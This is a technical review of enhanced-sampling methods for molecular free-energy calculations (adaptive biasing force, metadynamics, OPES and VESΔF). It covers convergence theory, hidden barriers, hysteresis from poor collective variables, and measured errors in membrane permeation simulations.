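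Suppose all copies start in the left well, already in equilibrium within it. Their density is twice the final density on the left and zero on the right, so H is ln 2, or about 0.69. But the ratio p/q is constant throughout the left well and changes only at the top of the barrier, where there are almost no copies. The Fisher information is therefore tiny, so ρ must also be tiny to satisfy the inequality in its definition. Raising the barrier from 5 to 15 kT lowers ρ by a factor of about 22,000.

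For the earlier molecule with a hidden barrier of 15 kT, the guaranteed rate is about 30,000 times lower than the rate of diffusion along s.

The same ρ has to work for the conditional distribution at every value of s, so the worst value of s determines the rate. Lelièvre, Otto and colleagues therefore define a good variable as one that makes ρ as large as possible. Lelièvre, Lin and Monmarché adopt essentially the same criterion, which depends only on the degrees of freedom the variable leaves out.

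The definition is hard to use for choosing a variable. Calculating ρ for a protein in water would require the conditional distributions, which the simulation samples poorly. Alrachid and Lelièvre (2015) extended the convergence proof to a two-dimensional variable in *Long-time convergence of an adaptive biasing force method: Variance reduction by Helmholtz projection*. They call the choice of a good variable "highly debatable" and say such analysis aims to quantify how efficient a method is once someone has chosen one.

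### When walls between channels do no harm

The theorem guarantees a minimum rate, and the real rate can be much higher. The simulations of deca-alanine described earlier gave reliable results even though, at some values of s, high barriers separated the channels into which the chain could buckle. The conditional distribution has several peaks at those values, so ρ is very small and the theorem guarantees only extremely slow convergence. Lelièvre and Minoukadeh tried to explain this discrepancy.

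In the model, each copy has a position (s, y) and a label, 0 or 1, for the channel it is in, and each channel has its own energy surface. The label flips at a fixed rate when s is in a certain region, where the two surfaces are identical. Elsewhere it cannot flip, as if the wall between the channels were infinitely high. When flips are possible everywhere, the convergence rate that the older proof guarantees is at most the flip rate, so the guarantee disappears as flips become rare.

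The new proof separates the error within each channel from the error in how the copies divide between the channels. The constant ρ now refers to configurations that share both the same s and the same channel, so the wall between the channels no longer affects it. A new quantity, θ, is the rate at which copies redistribute along s and between the channels once the bias has converged. The guaranteed rate is, up to an arbitrarily small correction,

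λ = min(Λ(θ), 4π²)

where Λ is an increasing function of θ. It is zero at a threshold θ_min, reaches ρ/2 at θ = ρ + 2θ_min and approaches ρ for very large θ. The height of the wall does not appear.

This works only if exchange is possible at some values of s. Otherwise each channel would keep the number of copies it started with. The average force at each s would then combine the two channels in the wrong proportions, and the bias would converge to a wrong profile.

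The free energy must also be a good bias within each channel, because the copies have to reach the region where they can switch channels. In the earlier example, the 6 kT climb made this difficult.

Lelièvre and Minoukadeh describe this as a requirement that the channels should not be too asymmetrical, and their threshold turns out to be very strict. It is

θ_min = 8 (C + M/√ρ)² K/c

where C is the steepest slope of either channel's profile, c is the lowest equilibrium density of either channel at any s, and K is the highest initial density along s. With two channels c is at most one half, and K is at least one, so θ_min is at least 16C². But θ can never exceed 4π², because even with instant switching the copies still have to diffuse along s. C must therefore be smaller than π/2.

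An energy that depends only on s has no effect here, since the bias cancels it. C limits the change in the gap between the two channels' profiles to less than 1.6 kT around the circle, but in the table the gap changes by 9 kT. The theorem therefore establishes that a high wall need not slow convergence, but it applies only to channels with nearly the same profile.

Having infinitely many copies also matters, because a single trajectory must return to the exchange region repeatedly to sample both channels in the right proportions, whereas many walkers can split between the channels, as they did for deca-alanine. If two channels are equally likely, the chance that eight independent walkers all enter the same one is below 1%. But if one channel receives only 5% of the walkers, all eight miss it 66% of the time, and 59 are needed for a 95% chance that at least one finds it.

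Lelièvre and Minoukadeh were unable to prove the result for the original method because they could not control the flow of probability from one channel to the other. In their model, the chance of a switch depends only on s, although in a real molecule it also depends on y because the molecule has to move through the intermediate configurations.

### Metadynamics with and without a separation of time scales

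For metadynamics, the theory depends on whether the rest of the molecule equilibrates quickly enough as the collective variable changes. *Convergence of metadynamics* (Jourdain, Lelièvre and Zitt, 2019) analyzes the original scheme, with hills of constant height and a time-averaged bias.

In the ideal case, called adiabatic separation, the collective variable s moves on its own in the landscape F(s), and the other motions have no separate influence on it. Under some restrictions on the shape of F, the averaged bias converges to −F(s), apart from a constant. The sum of F and the bias V evolves by the same rule whatever F is, and F only determines its starting value. So once the wells are full, the statistical error does not depend on the height of the barriers in F.

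The barriers affect only the time needed to fill the wells. In a version of the model where the variable hops along a row of sites, this time grows at most in proportion to the amount of bias, or "computational sand", required. Doubling the depth of a well then roughly doubles the filling time. Without a bias, deepening the well from 15 to 30 kT would multiply the time needed to escape it by 3.3 million.

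Without the separation, the averaged bias converges to the wrong answer. Jourdain and colleagues demonstrate this with four sites in a row. Sites 0 and 3 are wells with energies of 0 and 0.5 kT, and sites 1 and 2 form a saddle at 2 kT. The collective variable has only two values, one for sites 0 and 1 and one for sites 2 and 3. The bias raises each well and the neighbouring half of the saddle by the same amount, so it doesn't help the walker climb out.

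The average wait is exp(2) ≈ 7.4 time units in the left well and exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5 in the right one. Meanwhile the bias keeps growing at the deposition rate g. By the time the walker leaves, it has accumulated a bias of g times the wait, far more than it needed. The walker then has to stay in the other well until the two sides are level again, and only then does a new wait begin. Averaged over many such cycles, the difference in bias between right and left is approximately

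g (4.5 − 7.4) = −2.9 g

when g is large. The correct value is −0.48. With g = 1, the setting that Jourdain and colleagues use to illustrate the effect, the estimate is six times too large. It is also proportional to g, which is a setting of the program and has nothing to do with the molecule.

In a two-dimensional model with a continuous variable, the estimated slopes moved closer to the exact ones as the deposition rate was lowered from 10 to 1 to 0.1. Slow deposition thus removes the error, but it must be slow compared with the hidden motion. For a hidden barrier that takes 3.3 µs to cross, the bias would have to build up over many times 3.3 µs, which loses much of the advantage of using a bias.

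Well-tempered metadynamics lowers the deposition rate automatically. Jourdain and colleagues point out that if the rate falls too fast, the system may remain stuck in a metastable state. Badanin and Rogacheva add that as the hills shrink, the bias eventually changes slowly enough compared with motion along the collective variable, but only if that variable includes every slow motion.

### Four basins and a small rotation

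In *Testing Convergence of Different Free-Energy Methods in a Simple Analytical System* (2018), Paz and Abrams compared three methods on an energy surface whose exact profile they could calculate by numerical integration. They made the comparison because they had trouble with metadynamics in their earlier study of the prion protein.

The two-dimensional surface has four equally deep wells. Wells B and C lie ten units apart along x. Well A has the same x as B but lies ten units from it along y, and D has the same x as C but lies ten units from it in the opposite y direction. To get from A to D, a particle has to pass through B and C. The barrier along this route is about 9.3 energy units, or roughly 8 kT with kT = 1.19 units.

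With x as the collective variable, the barrier between B and C is visible, and those between A and B and between C and D are hidden. Paz and Abrams chose a temperature at which the particle still occasionally crossed the hidden barriers. They reasoned that barriers no run crosses would not make the results differ between runs.

The adaptive biasing force method, well-tempered metadynamics with a bias factor of 6, and on-the-fly parameterization (OTFP) were each run ten times. OTFP, which does not build up a bias from the system's history, uses a stiff spring to tie the collective variable to an auxiliary particle. This particle moves at a higher temperature and drags the system along. Its friction is 5,000 times that of the system, which keeps it slow enough for the system to adjust. The program records the average pull on the spring and fits a free-energy profile to it during the run.

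With x as the variable, all three methods did well. After 20 million steps, the typical deviation from the exact profile was below 0.5 energy units (about 0.4 kT). OTFP was the least accurate because its auxiliary particle moves so slowly. Surprisingly, all three methods also sped up the hidden transitions along y. As with parallel channels, the bias along x helps indirectly, by making the particle spend more time away from the centre of a well, at values of x where the hidden barrier is easier to cross.

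Paz and Abrams then rotated the variable by 26.6 degrees without changing the surface. The adaptive biasing force runs now got stuck in one region for almost their entire length, and metadynamics got stuck for long periods. OTFP also became less accurate but did not get stuck.

The positions of the wells explain this. The tangent of 26.6 degrees is one half, and A and D lie five units from the centre along x and ten along y. The rotation therefore gives both wells a value of zero on the new variable, the same as the top of the barrier between B and C. The profile along this variable has a deep minimum at zero because A and D are there. The adaptive methods fill this minimum by adding the same bias to every configuration with that value. A particle crossing from B to C must therefore overcome the added bias as well as the original barrier.

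By a rough estimate, the finished bias is at least as high at zero as at B and C, because the wells are equally deep. It raises B and the top of the barrier by about the same amount, so the particle must still climb the full 9.3 units. An unbiased simulation would cross this barrier at least as easily.

To test the explanation, Paz and Abrams deepened the Gaussian functions that form A and D from 15 units to 22.5. A complete bias then adds about 7.5 units to the barrier between B and C, which would make the wait about 500 times longer. Trapping now dominated the metadynamics runs, as it already had the adaptive biasing force runs, and OTFP behaved as before. With the original x as the variable, all three methods recovered the correct profile despite the deeper wells.

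Paz and Abrams recognise this as an example of Lelièvre and Minoukadeh's condition. The free energy along x is a good bias in each channel, but the free energy along the rotated variable is not. The profile did not reveal this problem. It had two minima before the rotation and three after, so the rotated variable might well have looked more informative.

In every case, the average over the ten runs was close to the exact profile, because the particle occasionally crossed the hidden barriers and the individual runs were therefore wrong in different ways. Averaging would not have helped if the barriers had been too high to cross. Paz and Abrams recommend OTFP when a researcher suspects hidden barriers, but Abrams helped develop the method, and the evidence here comes from a single particle in two dimensions. OTFP avoids making hidden barriers worse, but it does not lower them.

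### What the proofs leave out

Most molecular simulations track velocities, but nearly all the convergence proofs are for overdamped dynamics, which leaves them out. In 2025, Lelièvre, Lin and Monmarché gave the first proof of exponential convergence for an adaptive method with velocities, a variant of well-tempered metadynamics in which many copies of the system share a bias.

They treat the method as the search for a minimum. The quantity it minimises is

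𝓕(p) = ∫ U p dx + kT [∫ p ln p dx + α ∫ p_s ln p_s ds]

where p is the distribution of the copies, p_s is the distribution of their s values, and α + 1 is the bias factor. The last term rewards spreading out along s. Since 𝓕 is convex, it has only one minimum, which is the distribution that well-tempered metadynamics aims for. In this idealised setting, a distribution trapped behind a hidden barrier is only a slow stage on the way to the right answer.

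The guaranteed speed is another matter. For the overdamped version, one of their theorems gives the rate

(2D/β) exp(−Cα − mα/8ε)

where β is 1/kT, m is the number of collective variables, ε sets the width of the Gaussians, and C is a positive constant. D is the logarithmic Sobolev constant of the molecule without any bias, so it already contains the full effect of the barriers. The exponential makes the rate smaller still, and it gets worse as the bias gets stronger. For one variable with a bias factor of 5 and ε = 0.01, the last term alone contributes a factor of exp(−50). Lelièvre, Lin and Monmarché also derive rates for the overdamped version that do show an improvement over unbiased sampling. A researcher still could not use any of these formulas to decide how long to run a simulation.

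The idealised copies in the model of Lelièvre, Lin and Monmarché also differ from real simulations because they respond only to one another's present positions, whereas in ordinary metadynamics the bias depends on the whole history of the run. Proofs for single trajectories exist, but again only for overdamped dynamics. Lelièvre, Otto and colleagues assumed that the bias follows the average force instantly. They left open whether the method still converges when the program updates the bias gradually, which may be useful in practice.

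Recent theory has made little progress on hidden barriers. The 2026 proofs by Badanin and Rogacheva and in *A two-scale approach for sampling local free energy minimisers* both assume that sampling at fixed s is easy.

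## Why does the bias overshoot, and can a changing bias help?

Runs with a poor collective variable often cross the hidden barrier far sooner than the waiting times above imply. Those times apply to a bias that has settled. A bias that is still growing can build up in one basin until the molecule leaves by a route it would almost never take at equilibrium. Such escapes help researchers discover new states, but they distort the free energy estimates and become rare again once the bias settles.

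### How hysteresis develops

Invernizzi and Parrinello (2019), in *Making the best of a bad situation*, illustrate this with a single particle on a two-dimensional surface with two basins, A and B. They biased only the coordinate x, using well-tempered metadynamics with a bias factor of 10. The Gaussians soon filled basin A along x, but to reach B by the lowest-energy route, the particle also needed a rare fluctuation in y, which a bias on x cannot speed up. The program kept adding Gaussians to A during the wait, and the excess bias eventually made a higher-energy route accessible. Once the particle was in B, the excess bias in A kept it from returning until the program had added enough bias in B to compensate.

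For a rough calculation, suppose that A and B are equally deep, so that the correct bias is the same in both. The lowest route has a hidden barrier of 12 kT, at values of x that A also occupies. If the particle attempts this barrier once per picosecond, the average wait is 163 ns, whatever the bias in A. On another, steeper route, the particle climbs 20 kT to the x values of B without changing y first. Each kT of bias in A reduces this climb by 1 kT, because the x values of B have received no bias yet.

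If the bias in A grows by 1 kT per nanosecond, the climb falls to about 7 kT after 13 ns. A 7 kT barrier takes about a nanosecond to cross, so the particle leaves twelve times sooner than it would by the lowest route. But A now has 13 kT more bias than B. The corresponding steep route back crosses the x values of A, so the extra bias raises it to 33 kT, and the program has to deposit about 26 kT in B before the particle can return. B then has the surplus, and the bias difference keeps swinging between about +13 and −13 kT around a true value of zero.

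If the bias grew a hundred times more slowly, the steep route would open only after about 850 ns. The particle would almost certainly have crossed by the lowest route before then, and the typical surplus would be 1.6 kT. Slower deposition makes the swings smaller and the transitions rarer.

In the trajectory that Invernizzi and Parrinello show, the forward and backward crossings happen at different values of x. No single value of x separates the two basins, although it is easy to tell from the history of the run which one the particle is in. The swings shrink and eventually disappear as well-tempering reduces the size of the Gaussians.

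The estimated shape of each basin hardly changed after the first few transitions. Nearly all the remaining computing time went into estimating ΔF, the free-energy difference between the basins. The particle explores the inside of a basin quickly, but only transitions give information about the basins' relative heights. Even under a perfect static bias, the length of a visit to a basin varies by about as much as its average. The error in ΔF after N round trips is therefore roughly √(2/N) kT, which is 1.4 kT after one round trip and 0.2 kT after fifty.

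### A flat profile with the barrier still standing

*Exploration vs Convergence Speed in Adaptive-bias Enhanced Sampling* (Invernizzi and Parrinello, 2022) reports a more detailed test on the Müller potential, a standard two-dimensional test surface, with x as the collective variable. This variable separates the two main states well enough to measure ΔF. Exact integration gives 5.71 if x alone defines the states and 5.69 if both x and y define them.

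The profile F(x) has its maximum near x = 0, but the real transition state is near x = −0.7 and y = 0.6, where x is within the range of the left-hand basin. Any bias on x therefore raises the transition state almost as much as the basin below it. When Invernizzi and Parrinello added the fully converged well-tempered bias with γ = 20, the profile along x became almost flat, but the barrier on the full surface fell only from about 16 to about 14 kT.

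Lowering the barrier by 2 kT makes transitions exp(2) ≈ 7 times faster. The particle should still need about exp(14), or 1.2 million, uncorrelated samples per transition, which is about 600 million steps at one sample every 500 steps. Simulations with the fixed bias gave approximately this rate. These runs used the correct bias from the first step, so an inaccurate estimate of F(x) can't explain the slow rate.

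A bias on y, by contrast, removes most of the real barrier. The profile along y also has a higher maximum than the profile along x, so a researcher who preferred the variable with the lower apparent barrier would have wrongly picked x.

### Three methods, 25 runs each

Invernizzi and Parrinello then compared OPES, well-tempered metadynamics and OPES-explore. OPES weights each Gaussian in its histogram by exp(V/kT), but OPES-explore gives them all the same weight. The OPES-explore histogram p(s) therefore estimates the distribution that the biased run is actually sampling. At convergence p(s) is proportional to P(s)^(1/γ), so P(s) is proportional to p(s)^γ, and the bias after n deposits becomes

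Vₙ(s) = (γ − 1) kT ln(pₙ(s)/Zₙ + ε)

where Zₙ and ε have the same roles as in OPES. With γ = 20 the factor in front of the logarithm is 19 kT, compared with 0.95 kT in OPES. If the estimated probability at one place doubles relative to another, OPES raises the bias there by about 0.7 kT and OPES-explore by 13 kT. A particle that stays in one basin makes the histogram more uneven, and the OPES-explore bias soon pushes it out.

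All runs started in the left-hand basin and were shorter than the average wait for a transition under the converged bias. OPES-explore and metadynamics still produced many transitions. Both populated the two basins much as the target distribution requires, but their biases swung widely around the correct value. OPES usually crossed to the other basin and back only once. Its bias quickly settled close to the converged one, but its basin populations remained far from the target.

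OPES gave the best average estimate of ΔF at every stage, despite having the fewest transitions. Hulm, Schiller and Ochsenfeld (2025), in *Combining Fast Exploration with Accurate Reweighting in the OPES-eABF Hybrid Sampling Method*, explain that OPES gets its early transitions because its bias almost immediately reaches roughly the barrier height set by the user, which drives the system across. The bias then becomes quasi-static, so the run collects samples that are close to equilibrium under a known bias, and exp(V/kT) is the right weight for them. A single run is still far from accurate after one round trip, but the errors of different runs are largely independent, so the average improves with more runs.

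In OPES-explore and metadynamics, the changing bias drove most transitions, and did so similarly in every run. The 25 runs therefore shared a systematic error, which remained even when Invernizzi and Parrinello also averaged over time to remove the swings. Reweighting did not remove the error either. For OPES-explore, it gave an inaccurate value with a very small statistical uncertainty. For metadynamics, one common reweighting scheme agreed with the estimate obtained directly from the bias even while the run was far from converged. Another was very unreliable unless the bias had become quasi-static or the early part of the run was left out.

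*Equilibrium free energies from non-equilibrium metadynamics* (2008) proves that the metadynamics bias, averaged over independent runs, equals minus the free energy exactly. Like the convergence proofs described earlier, this proof assumes that every other motion relaxes quickly. The motion along y on the Müller potential does not, so the failure of averaging there is consistent with the theorem.

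With enough time, all three methods reach the same bias, and the systematic error shrinks as they approach it. The size of the error depends on the system and the collective variable, and Invernizzi and Parrinello consider it hard to predict.

### The exploration-convergence trade-off

Reweighting requires a quasi-static bias, and with a suboptimal variable the bias must change slowly even compared with crossings of the hidden barrier. The system then has to wait for those crossings to happen. A faster-changing bias can force transitions but gives no reliable equilibrium averages. Invernizzi and Parrinello call this the exploration-convergence trade-off and regard it as an intrinsic limit of adaptive methods with suboptimal variables.

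They distinguish it from the "exit time" problem, which also affects good variables. When a run enters a new basin, a bias that has already settled adapts slowly, and the second escape can take much longer than the first. In OPES, the normalisation Zₙ solves this unless the new basin lies at values of s that the run has already visited. In that case Zₙ stays the same, but OPES-explore can still reshape its bias there.

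When the collective variables are poor, a method that favors exploration can find states much faster, as tests on alanine tetrapeptide show. This molecule has eight metastable states, one for each combination of signs of its three φ angles. With a bias on these angles, OPES and OPES-explore found the states equally fast. Invernizzi and Parrinello then biased the three ψ angles instead, which are suboptimal. Every method took about a hundred times longer, and OPES struggled to find all eight states within 100 ns. OPES-explore was roughly ten times faster than metadynamics with standard settings. Metadynamics matched that speed when its Gaussians were ten times higher, at 12 kJ/mol (almost 5 kT), but this height is unusual for a biomolecule and could make other simulations unstable. Parallel-bias metadynamics, a popular variant for many variables, never found all eight states with any of the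 settings they tried.

These runs measured only how quickly a method visits the states. Getting converged free energies from OPES-explore with the ψ angles would take much longer. If the variable is too poor, both OPES-explore and metadynamics may fail to leave the first state.

In principle, one can use statistics from a system out of equilibrium. The Jarzynski equality, exp(−ΔF/kT) = ⟨exp(−W/kT)⟩, relates a free-energy difference to the work W done in repeated fast transformations. *Reweighted Jarzynski sampling* (2021) uses such work measurements to learn a bias, then keeps that bias fixed and reweights the resulting trajectory. The fixed bias must still allow sufficient sampling.

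### Optimising one number

Invernizzi and Parrinello address hysteresis more directly in their 2019 paper with a two-step method called VESΔF. If a run converges quickly on the basin shapes but slowly on ΔF, a researcher can determine the shapes first and then let the program adjust only ΔF.

In the first step, several independent metadynamics runs start in basin A, and each stops at its first transition. The average of their biases gives the local free energy F_A(s), and runs from basin B give F_B(s) in the same way. Hysteresis helps here because the surplus bias pushes each run well into the transition region before it escapes, so the two local profiles overlap and join smoothly. The profiles need to be accurate only to about 1 kT.

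The full profile is then

F(s) = −kT ln[exp(−F_A(s)/kT)/Z_A + exp(−F_B(s)/kT)/Z_B · exp(−ΔF/kT)]

where Z_A and Z_B normalise the two local distributions. ΔF is the only unknown, and the bias is −(1 − 1/γ) F(s).

Invernizzi and Parrinello warn against determining ΔF by matching the two profiles where they overlap, as WHAM does with umbrella-sampling windows. Their reason is that the profiles, like the mismatched windows described earlier, overlap only along s. Adding more windows would not help.

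The second step instead uses variationally enhanced sampling (VES), which Valsson and Parrinello introduced in 2014. VES looks for the bias that minimises

Ω[V] = kT ln[∫ exp(−(F + V)/kT) ds / ∫ exp(−F/kT) ds] + ∫ p(s) V(s) ds

Here p(s) is the distribution that the user wants to sample, in this case the well-tempered one. Ω is convex in V and is minimal when the simulation samples p(s). With ΔF as the only parameter, the slope of Ω depends on the difference between how much the run samples the values of s typical of B and how much p(s) requires. If the run spends too much time there, the program adjusts ΔF and with it the bias. A damping factor makes the adjustments progressively smaller, so the bias soon becomes quasi-static and most of the run is suitable for reweighting. Taking the final ΔF from the reweighted profile also corrects for inaccurate basin shapes from the first step.

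In the two-dimensional model, both VESΔF and well-tempered metadynamics quickly gave a rough estimate of ΔF. The metadynamics bias then kept oscillating, while the VESΔF bias moved smoothly and the reweighted estimate from VESΔF converged faster.

Alanine dipeptide in vacuum was a harder test, because Invernizzi and Parrinello deliberately ignored φ and biased only ψ. They first ran ten short simulations from each of the two main basins. The molecule took an average of 0.55 ns to leave the more stable basin and 0.16 ns to leave the other, so this step needed only about 7 ns in total. For the second step, they compared 100 independent runs per method. VESΔF did much better than both well-tempered metadynamics and transition-tempered metadynamics, a variant that starts to shrink its Gaussians only after the bias has connected the known basins. The reweighted metadynamics estimates were also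 systematically shifted until the runs had collected more data. Using several walkers that shared one bias improved sampling of the neglected motion and sped up convergence further. But a simulation that biases φ would still need orders of magnitude less computing time than VESΔF with ψ.

The last test was the freezing of liquid sodium at 350 K. The variable was based on peaks in the structure factor, which X-ray diffraction measures. It was one of the best available for this system but still showed some hysteresis. VESΔF again converged faster than metadynamics, so the method is useful for reasonable variables as well as very poor ones. However, it requires the researcher to know the relevant basins, and Invernizzi and Parrinello advise against it when a system has many secondary minima, as a crystal with defects can.

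### Newer comparisons

When the variables are good, the choice of method matters less. In *A Force-Kernel Reformulation of the Extended-System Adaptive Biasing Force ...*, Kang, Verma and colleagues (2026) compared well-tempered metadynamics, OPES and two adaptive-force methods on alanine dipeptide in water. The methods covered the landscape at different speeds, but all four became comparably accurate given enough time.

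Several groups have tried to combine exploration with convergence. *Enhanced Sampling with Sub-optimal Collective Variables* (2024) joins OPES and OPES-explore in one algorithm whose target distribution changes with time. It reports accurate free energies with a manageable amount of computation for a two-dimensional model, the small protein chignolin, and a ligand that binds to the enzyme trypsin on a timescale of milliseconds. *Integrated Alchemical and Conformational Enhanced Sampling for Solvation Free Energy Calculations* applies the two OPES biases together to a single variable with the same aim.

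Hulm and colleagues separate the changing bias from the molecule. As in on-the-fly parameterization (OTFP), a spring ties the collective variable to an artificial particle. The OPES bias and an adaptive biasing force act only on this particle. The only added force on the molecule comes from the spring, whose strength never changes, so reweighting does not depend on whether the bias has converged. They report faster exploration than with OPES and accurate probabilities for the configurations that the run visits, but the method does not lower the hidden barrier.

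In the most systematic recent comparison, *Efficient strategies for obtaining accurate kinetics from biased simulations*, Pal, Mazzaferro and colleagues (2026) measured rates instead of free energies. They studied the unfolding of a small protein domain in a simplified model. In 400 unbiased runs, the domain unfolded in 0.65 µs on average. They then applied growing biases (metadynamics) and nearly static ones (OPES and VES) to four variables of decreasing quality.

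The usual way to recover the true rate is to divide the biased rate by ⟨exp(V/kT)⟩. This assumes that each kT of bias lowers the real barrier by 1 kT. Pal and colleagues instead divide by ⟨exp(qV/kT)⟩ and fit q, the fraction of the bias that actually helps the molecule escape. (They write it as γ, but it is unrelated to the bias factor.) For well-tempered metadynamics, the standard estimate became useless as the variable got worse:

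| Biased variable | Median fitted q, slow deposition | Standard estimates within a factor of 2.7 of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of native contacts | 0.90 | 82% |
| Deviation from the folded structure | 0.85 | 58% |
| Radius of gyration | 0.74 | 38% |
| Distance between the chain ends | 0.35 | 1% |

With q fitted, 84 to 88% of the estimates were that accurate for every variable. The nearly static OPES bias made the errors easier to control. For the end-to-end distance, the standard OPES estimate was about ten times too low, whereas many metadynamics estimates were more than 400 times too low. But metadynamics with a fitted q needed the least computation to reach a given accuracy for this variable.

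A growing bias can therefore give good rates with a poor variable if the analysis accounts for the wasted part of the bias and the bias grows slowly enough. Of the 273 metadynamics settings that left at least 2 kT of the barrier and spaced Gaussians at least 0.3 relaxation times of the variable apart, 271 gave accurate rates. When Gaussians were added much faster, fitting q no longer made the estimate accurate.

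The barriers in this benchmark were only about 6 to 7 kT. In a colder version with a barrier of about 16 kT along the best variable, biasing the end-to-end distance gave errors of up to a factor of 7 even with q fitted. An unfolding rate also requires only one-way escapes, whereas a free-energy difference depends on the return as well, where the surplus bias causes errors.

### Which strategy to use

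A fast-changing bias is a sensible start for a new system. Trizio and colleagues recommend OPES-explore for unfamiliar systems or variables. They say researchers often use it first to discover the states, then build better variables from the results, and finally converge the free energy with OPES. The free energies from the exploratory stage are only rough estimates.

If the variable cannot be improved, the best method depends on how poor it is. The *Action* page on OPES in the manual for PLUMED, a widely used sampling library, recommends OPES over metadynamics for variables that are merely suboptimal. For variables that merge different states, it suggests OPES-explore or metadynamics, but warns that the run will probably not converge and the estimate will contain systematic errors. Trizio and colleagues suggest OPES-explore for suboptimal variables in general, because OPES easily gets stuck.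 In the Müller test, OPES-explore produced more transitions, while OPES gave the better average ΔF over 25 runs, which supports both recommendations for different purposes.

The OPES result depends on that average. Trizio and colleagues note that OPES sometimes makes a poor first guess of the bias, especially with a poor variable, and they advise running several simulations from different initial conditions. They also recommend starting in the deepest basin, if it is known. VESΔF is a reasonable alternative when only two states matter and both are known.

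If the main aim is to speed up transitions, a researcher can also restart the simulation repeatedly. Blumer, Reuveni and Hirshberg (2023), in *Resetting Metadynamics*, found that restarts made metadynamics with suboptimal variables about as fast as with optimal ones, with almost no extra computation. They also propose a way to recover the unbiased average transition time from these runs.

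## How large are the errors in real molecular systems?

Most of the tests described so far used toy models or small peptides with a known reference. For a pair of proteins or a drug in a membrane, nobody knows the exact free-energy profile, so researchers estimate the error indirectly. They repeat the calculation from different starting structures, extend it to many times its original length, or check whether the profile has a symmetry that the true one must have. All of these checks can miss a slow motion that no run has completed, but they have revealed errors from about 1 to almost 30 kcal/mol.

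### Amino acid side chains in a membrane

A lipid bilayer, the basic structure of cell membranes, consists of two sheets of lipid molecules called leaflets. The lipids' oily tails meet in the middle, and their charged headgroups face the water on either side. To calculate how readily a molecule enters, researchers usually bias its insertion depth z, which is its perpendicular distance from the centre of the bilayer. Neale and Pomès (2016), in *Sampling errors in free energy simulations of small molecules in lipid bilayers*, call this by far the most common variable. They count free energy profiles for more than 100 small molecules in at least forty publications from the preceding three years.

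Neale, Bennett and colleagues (2011) ran the most thorough test of this variable in *Statistical Convergence of Equilibrium Properties in Simulations of Molecular Solutes*. They studied two small solutes: methylpropane, which stands in for the oily side chain of the amino acid leucine, and n-propylguanidinium, which stands in for the positively charged side chain of arginine. They used umbrella sampling with windows 0.1 nm apart and simulated each window for 205 ns. They repeated the calculation from different bilayer structures and solute orientations, which gave 24 separate profiles for the leucine analogue and 36 for the arginine analogue. The simulations totaled more than 400 µs.

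From each profile they calculated a binding free energy ΔG. With F(z) set to zero in water, the definition amounts to

exp(−ΔG/kT) = (1/L) ∫₀ᴸ exp(−F(z)/kT) dz

where L = 3 nm covers one leaflet and the water just outside it. The left-hand side is a partition coefficient, the average concentration of the solute in this region divided by its concentration in water.

MacCallum, Bennett and Tieleman had simulated the same solutes in 2008, with two sets of windows each. Their windows lasted 25 ns for the leucine analogue and 85 ns for the arginine analogue, and Neale and colleagues extended these older runs to 205 ns as well. The binding free energies, in kcal/mol, were:

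| | Leucine analogue | Arginine analogue |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 runs, two sets | −3.37 and −2.57 | −4.56 and −2.81 |
| 2008 runs extended to 205 ns | −4.16 and −3.76 | −4.70 and −4.69 |
| New runs, range | −4.80 to −3.70 | −9.12 to −4.00 |
| New runs, mean | −4.10 | −6.71 |

For the leucine analogue, the average over the new runs stayed constant once the first 5 ns of each window were left out. The 2008 average was 1.1 kcal/mol too weak, which makes the partition coefficient about six times too small, but longer runs removed most of this error.

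The arginine analogue was much harder to converge. The average over all 36 sets kept drifting for the first 125 ns per window, which is longer than the 2008 runs lasted. The 2008 average was 3 kcal/mol too weak, which made the partition coefficient too small by a factor of about 160 at the simulated temperature of 298 K (exp(3/0.592) ≈ 160). Even after Neale and colleagues discarded the first 125 ns, the strongest and weakest of the 36 results differed by 5.1 kcal/mol, or a factor of more than 5,000 in the partition coefficient. Only 18 of the 36 lay within 1 kcal/mol of the mean, so a researcher who runs a single set of windows, as was usual at the time, has about an even chance of an error larger than 1 kcal/mol.

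The two extended runs from 2008 agreed with each other to within 0.01 kcal/mol, yet both differed by 2 kcal/mol from the mean of the new runs. With a spread this wide, close agreement between two calculations can be a coincidence.

### The membrane as the hidden variable

The slow motion in these simulations is a change in membrane shape, which z does not describe. When methylpropane approaches from the water, the headgroups draw back and leave a dent in the surface. Once the solute is slightly deeper, the surface bulges outwards and encloses it. At equilibrium, the change from dent to bulge happens abruptly between 2.1 and 2.0 nm from the centre. In the 2008 simulations, the windows at 1.9 and 2.0 nm started with a dent and kept it throughout.

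These two windows caused the entire 1 kcal/mol error. Umbrella sampling builds a free energy profile from local slopes, so an error in one slope shifts everything beyond it. In their review, Neale and Pomès attribute the error to an interval only 0.1 nm wide. The two states being compared, solute in water and solute deep in the membrane, were both well sampled, but the free energy difference between them was still wrong by about 20%.

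The arginine analogue first approaches with its charged end towards the membrane, which bulges towards it because the analogue attracts the headgroups. Near 2.0 nm the analogue turns around, so that its oily end is in the membrane and its charged end faces the water. The membrane surface then has to change from a bulge to a dent to stay in contact with the charge. The hidden barrier is harder to cross because the analogue and the membrane have to rearrange together. Neale and colleagues found the largest differences from the 2008 profile near 2.4 nm, 2.0 nm and 0.1 nm.

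The difference near 0.1 nm arises when the solute crosses the middle of the membrane. Even there, arginine keeps its water and headgroups, which follow it inwards and form a funnel-shaped defect from one surface to the centre. Once the solute has passed the centre, a funnel from the other surface, which is now closer, has a lower energy, so the old funnel should close and a new one should open. In a bilayer of POPC, another common lipid, a funnel on the wrong side can last more than 1 µs per window when the solute is within 0.2 nm of the centre, according to Neale and Pomès. This reverses the slope of the profile where it is steepest and can lower the estimated barrier by more than 2 kcal/mol. If the rate of crossing depends exponentially on the barrier, an error of 2 kcal/mol makes the predicted rate about 30 times too high.

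The 2011 simulations also showed no sign of the error at the centre. The profile did not drift there because the solute takes longer to turn around than the simulations lasted. The error hardly affects the binding free energy, since the solute spends almost no time at the centre, but the barrier to crossing the membrane depends on this region.

### A barrier of 41 or 12 kcal/mol

The largest error comes from simulations of the complete amino acid arginine in *Free Energy Calculations of Membrane Permeation* (2017). The two sides of the simulated membrane were identical, so the barrier should have been the same from both, but well-tempered metadynamics along z gave 41 kcal/mol from one side and 12 kcal/mol from the other.

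As the bias drove arginine through the membrane, lipid phosphate groups stuck to it and moved with it. The bias then had to supply the energy to distort the membrane as well as to insert arginine. This is the same hysteresis as in the two-basin model described earlier, with the membrane as the neglected coordinate.

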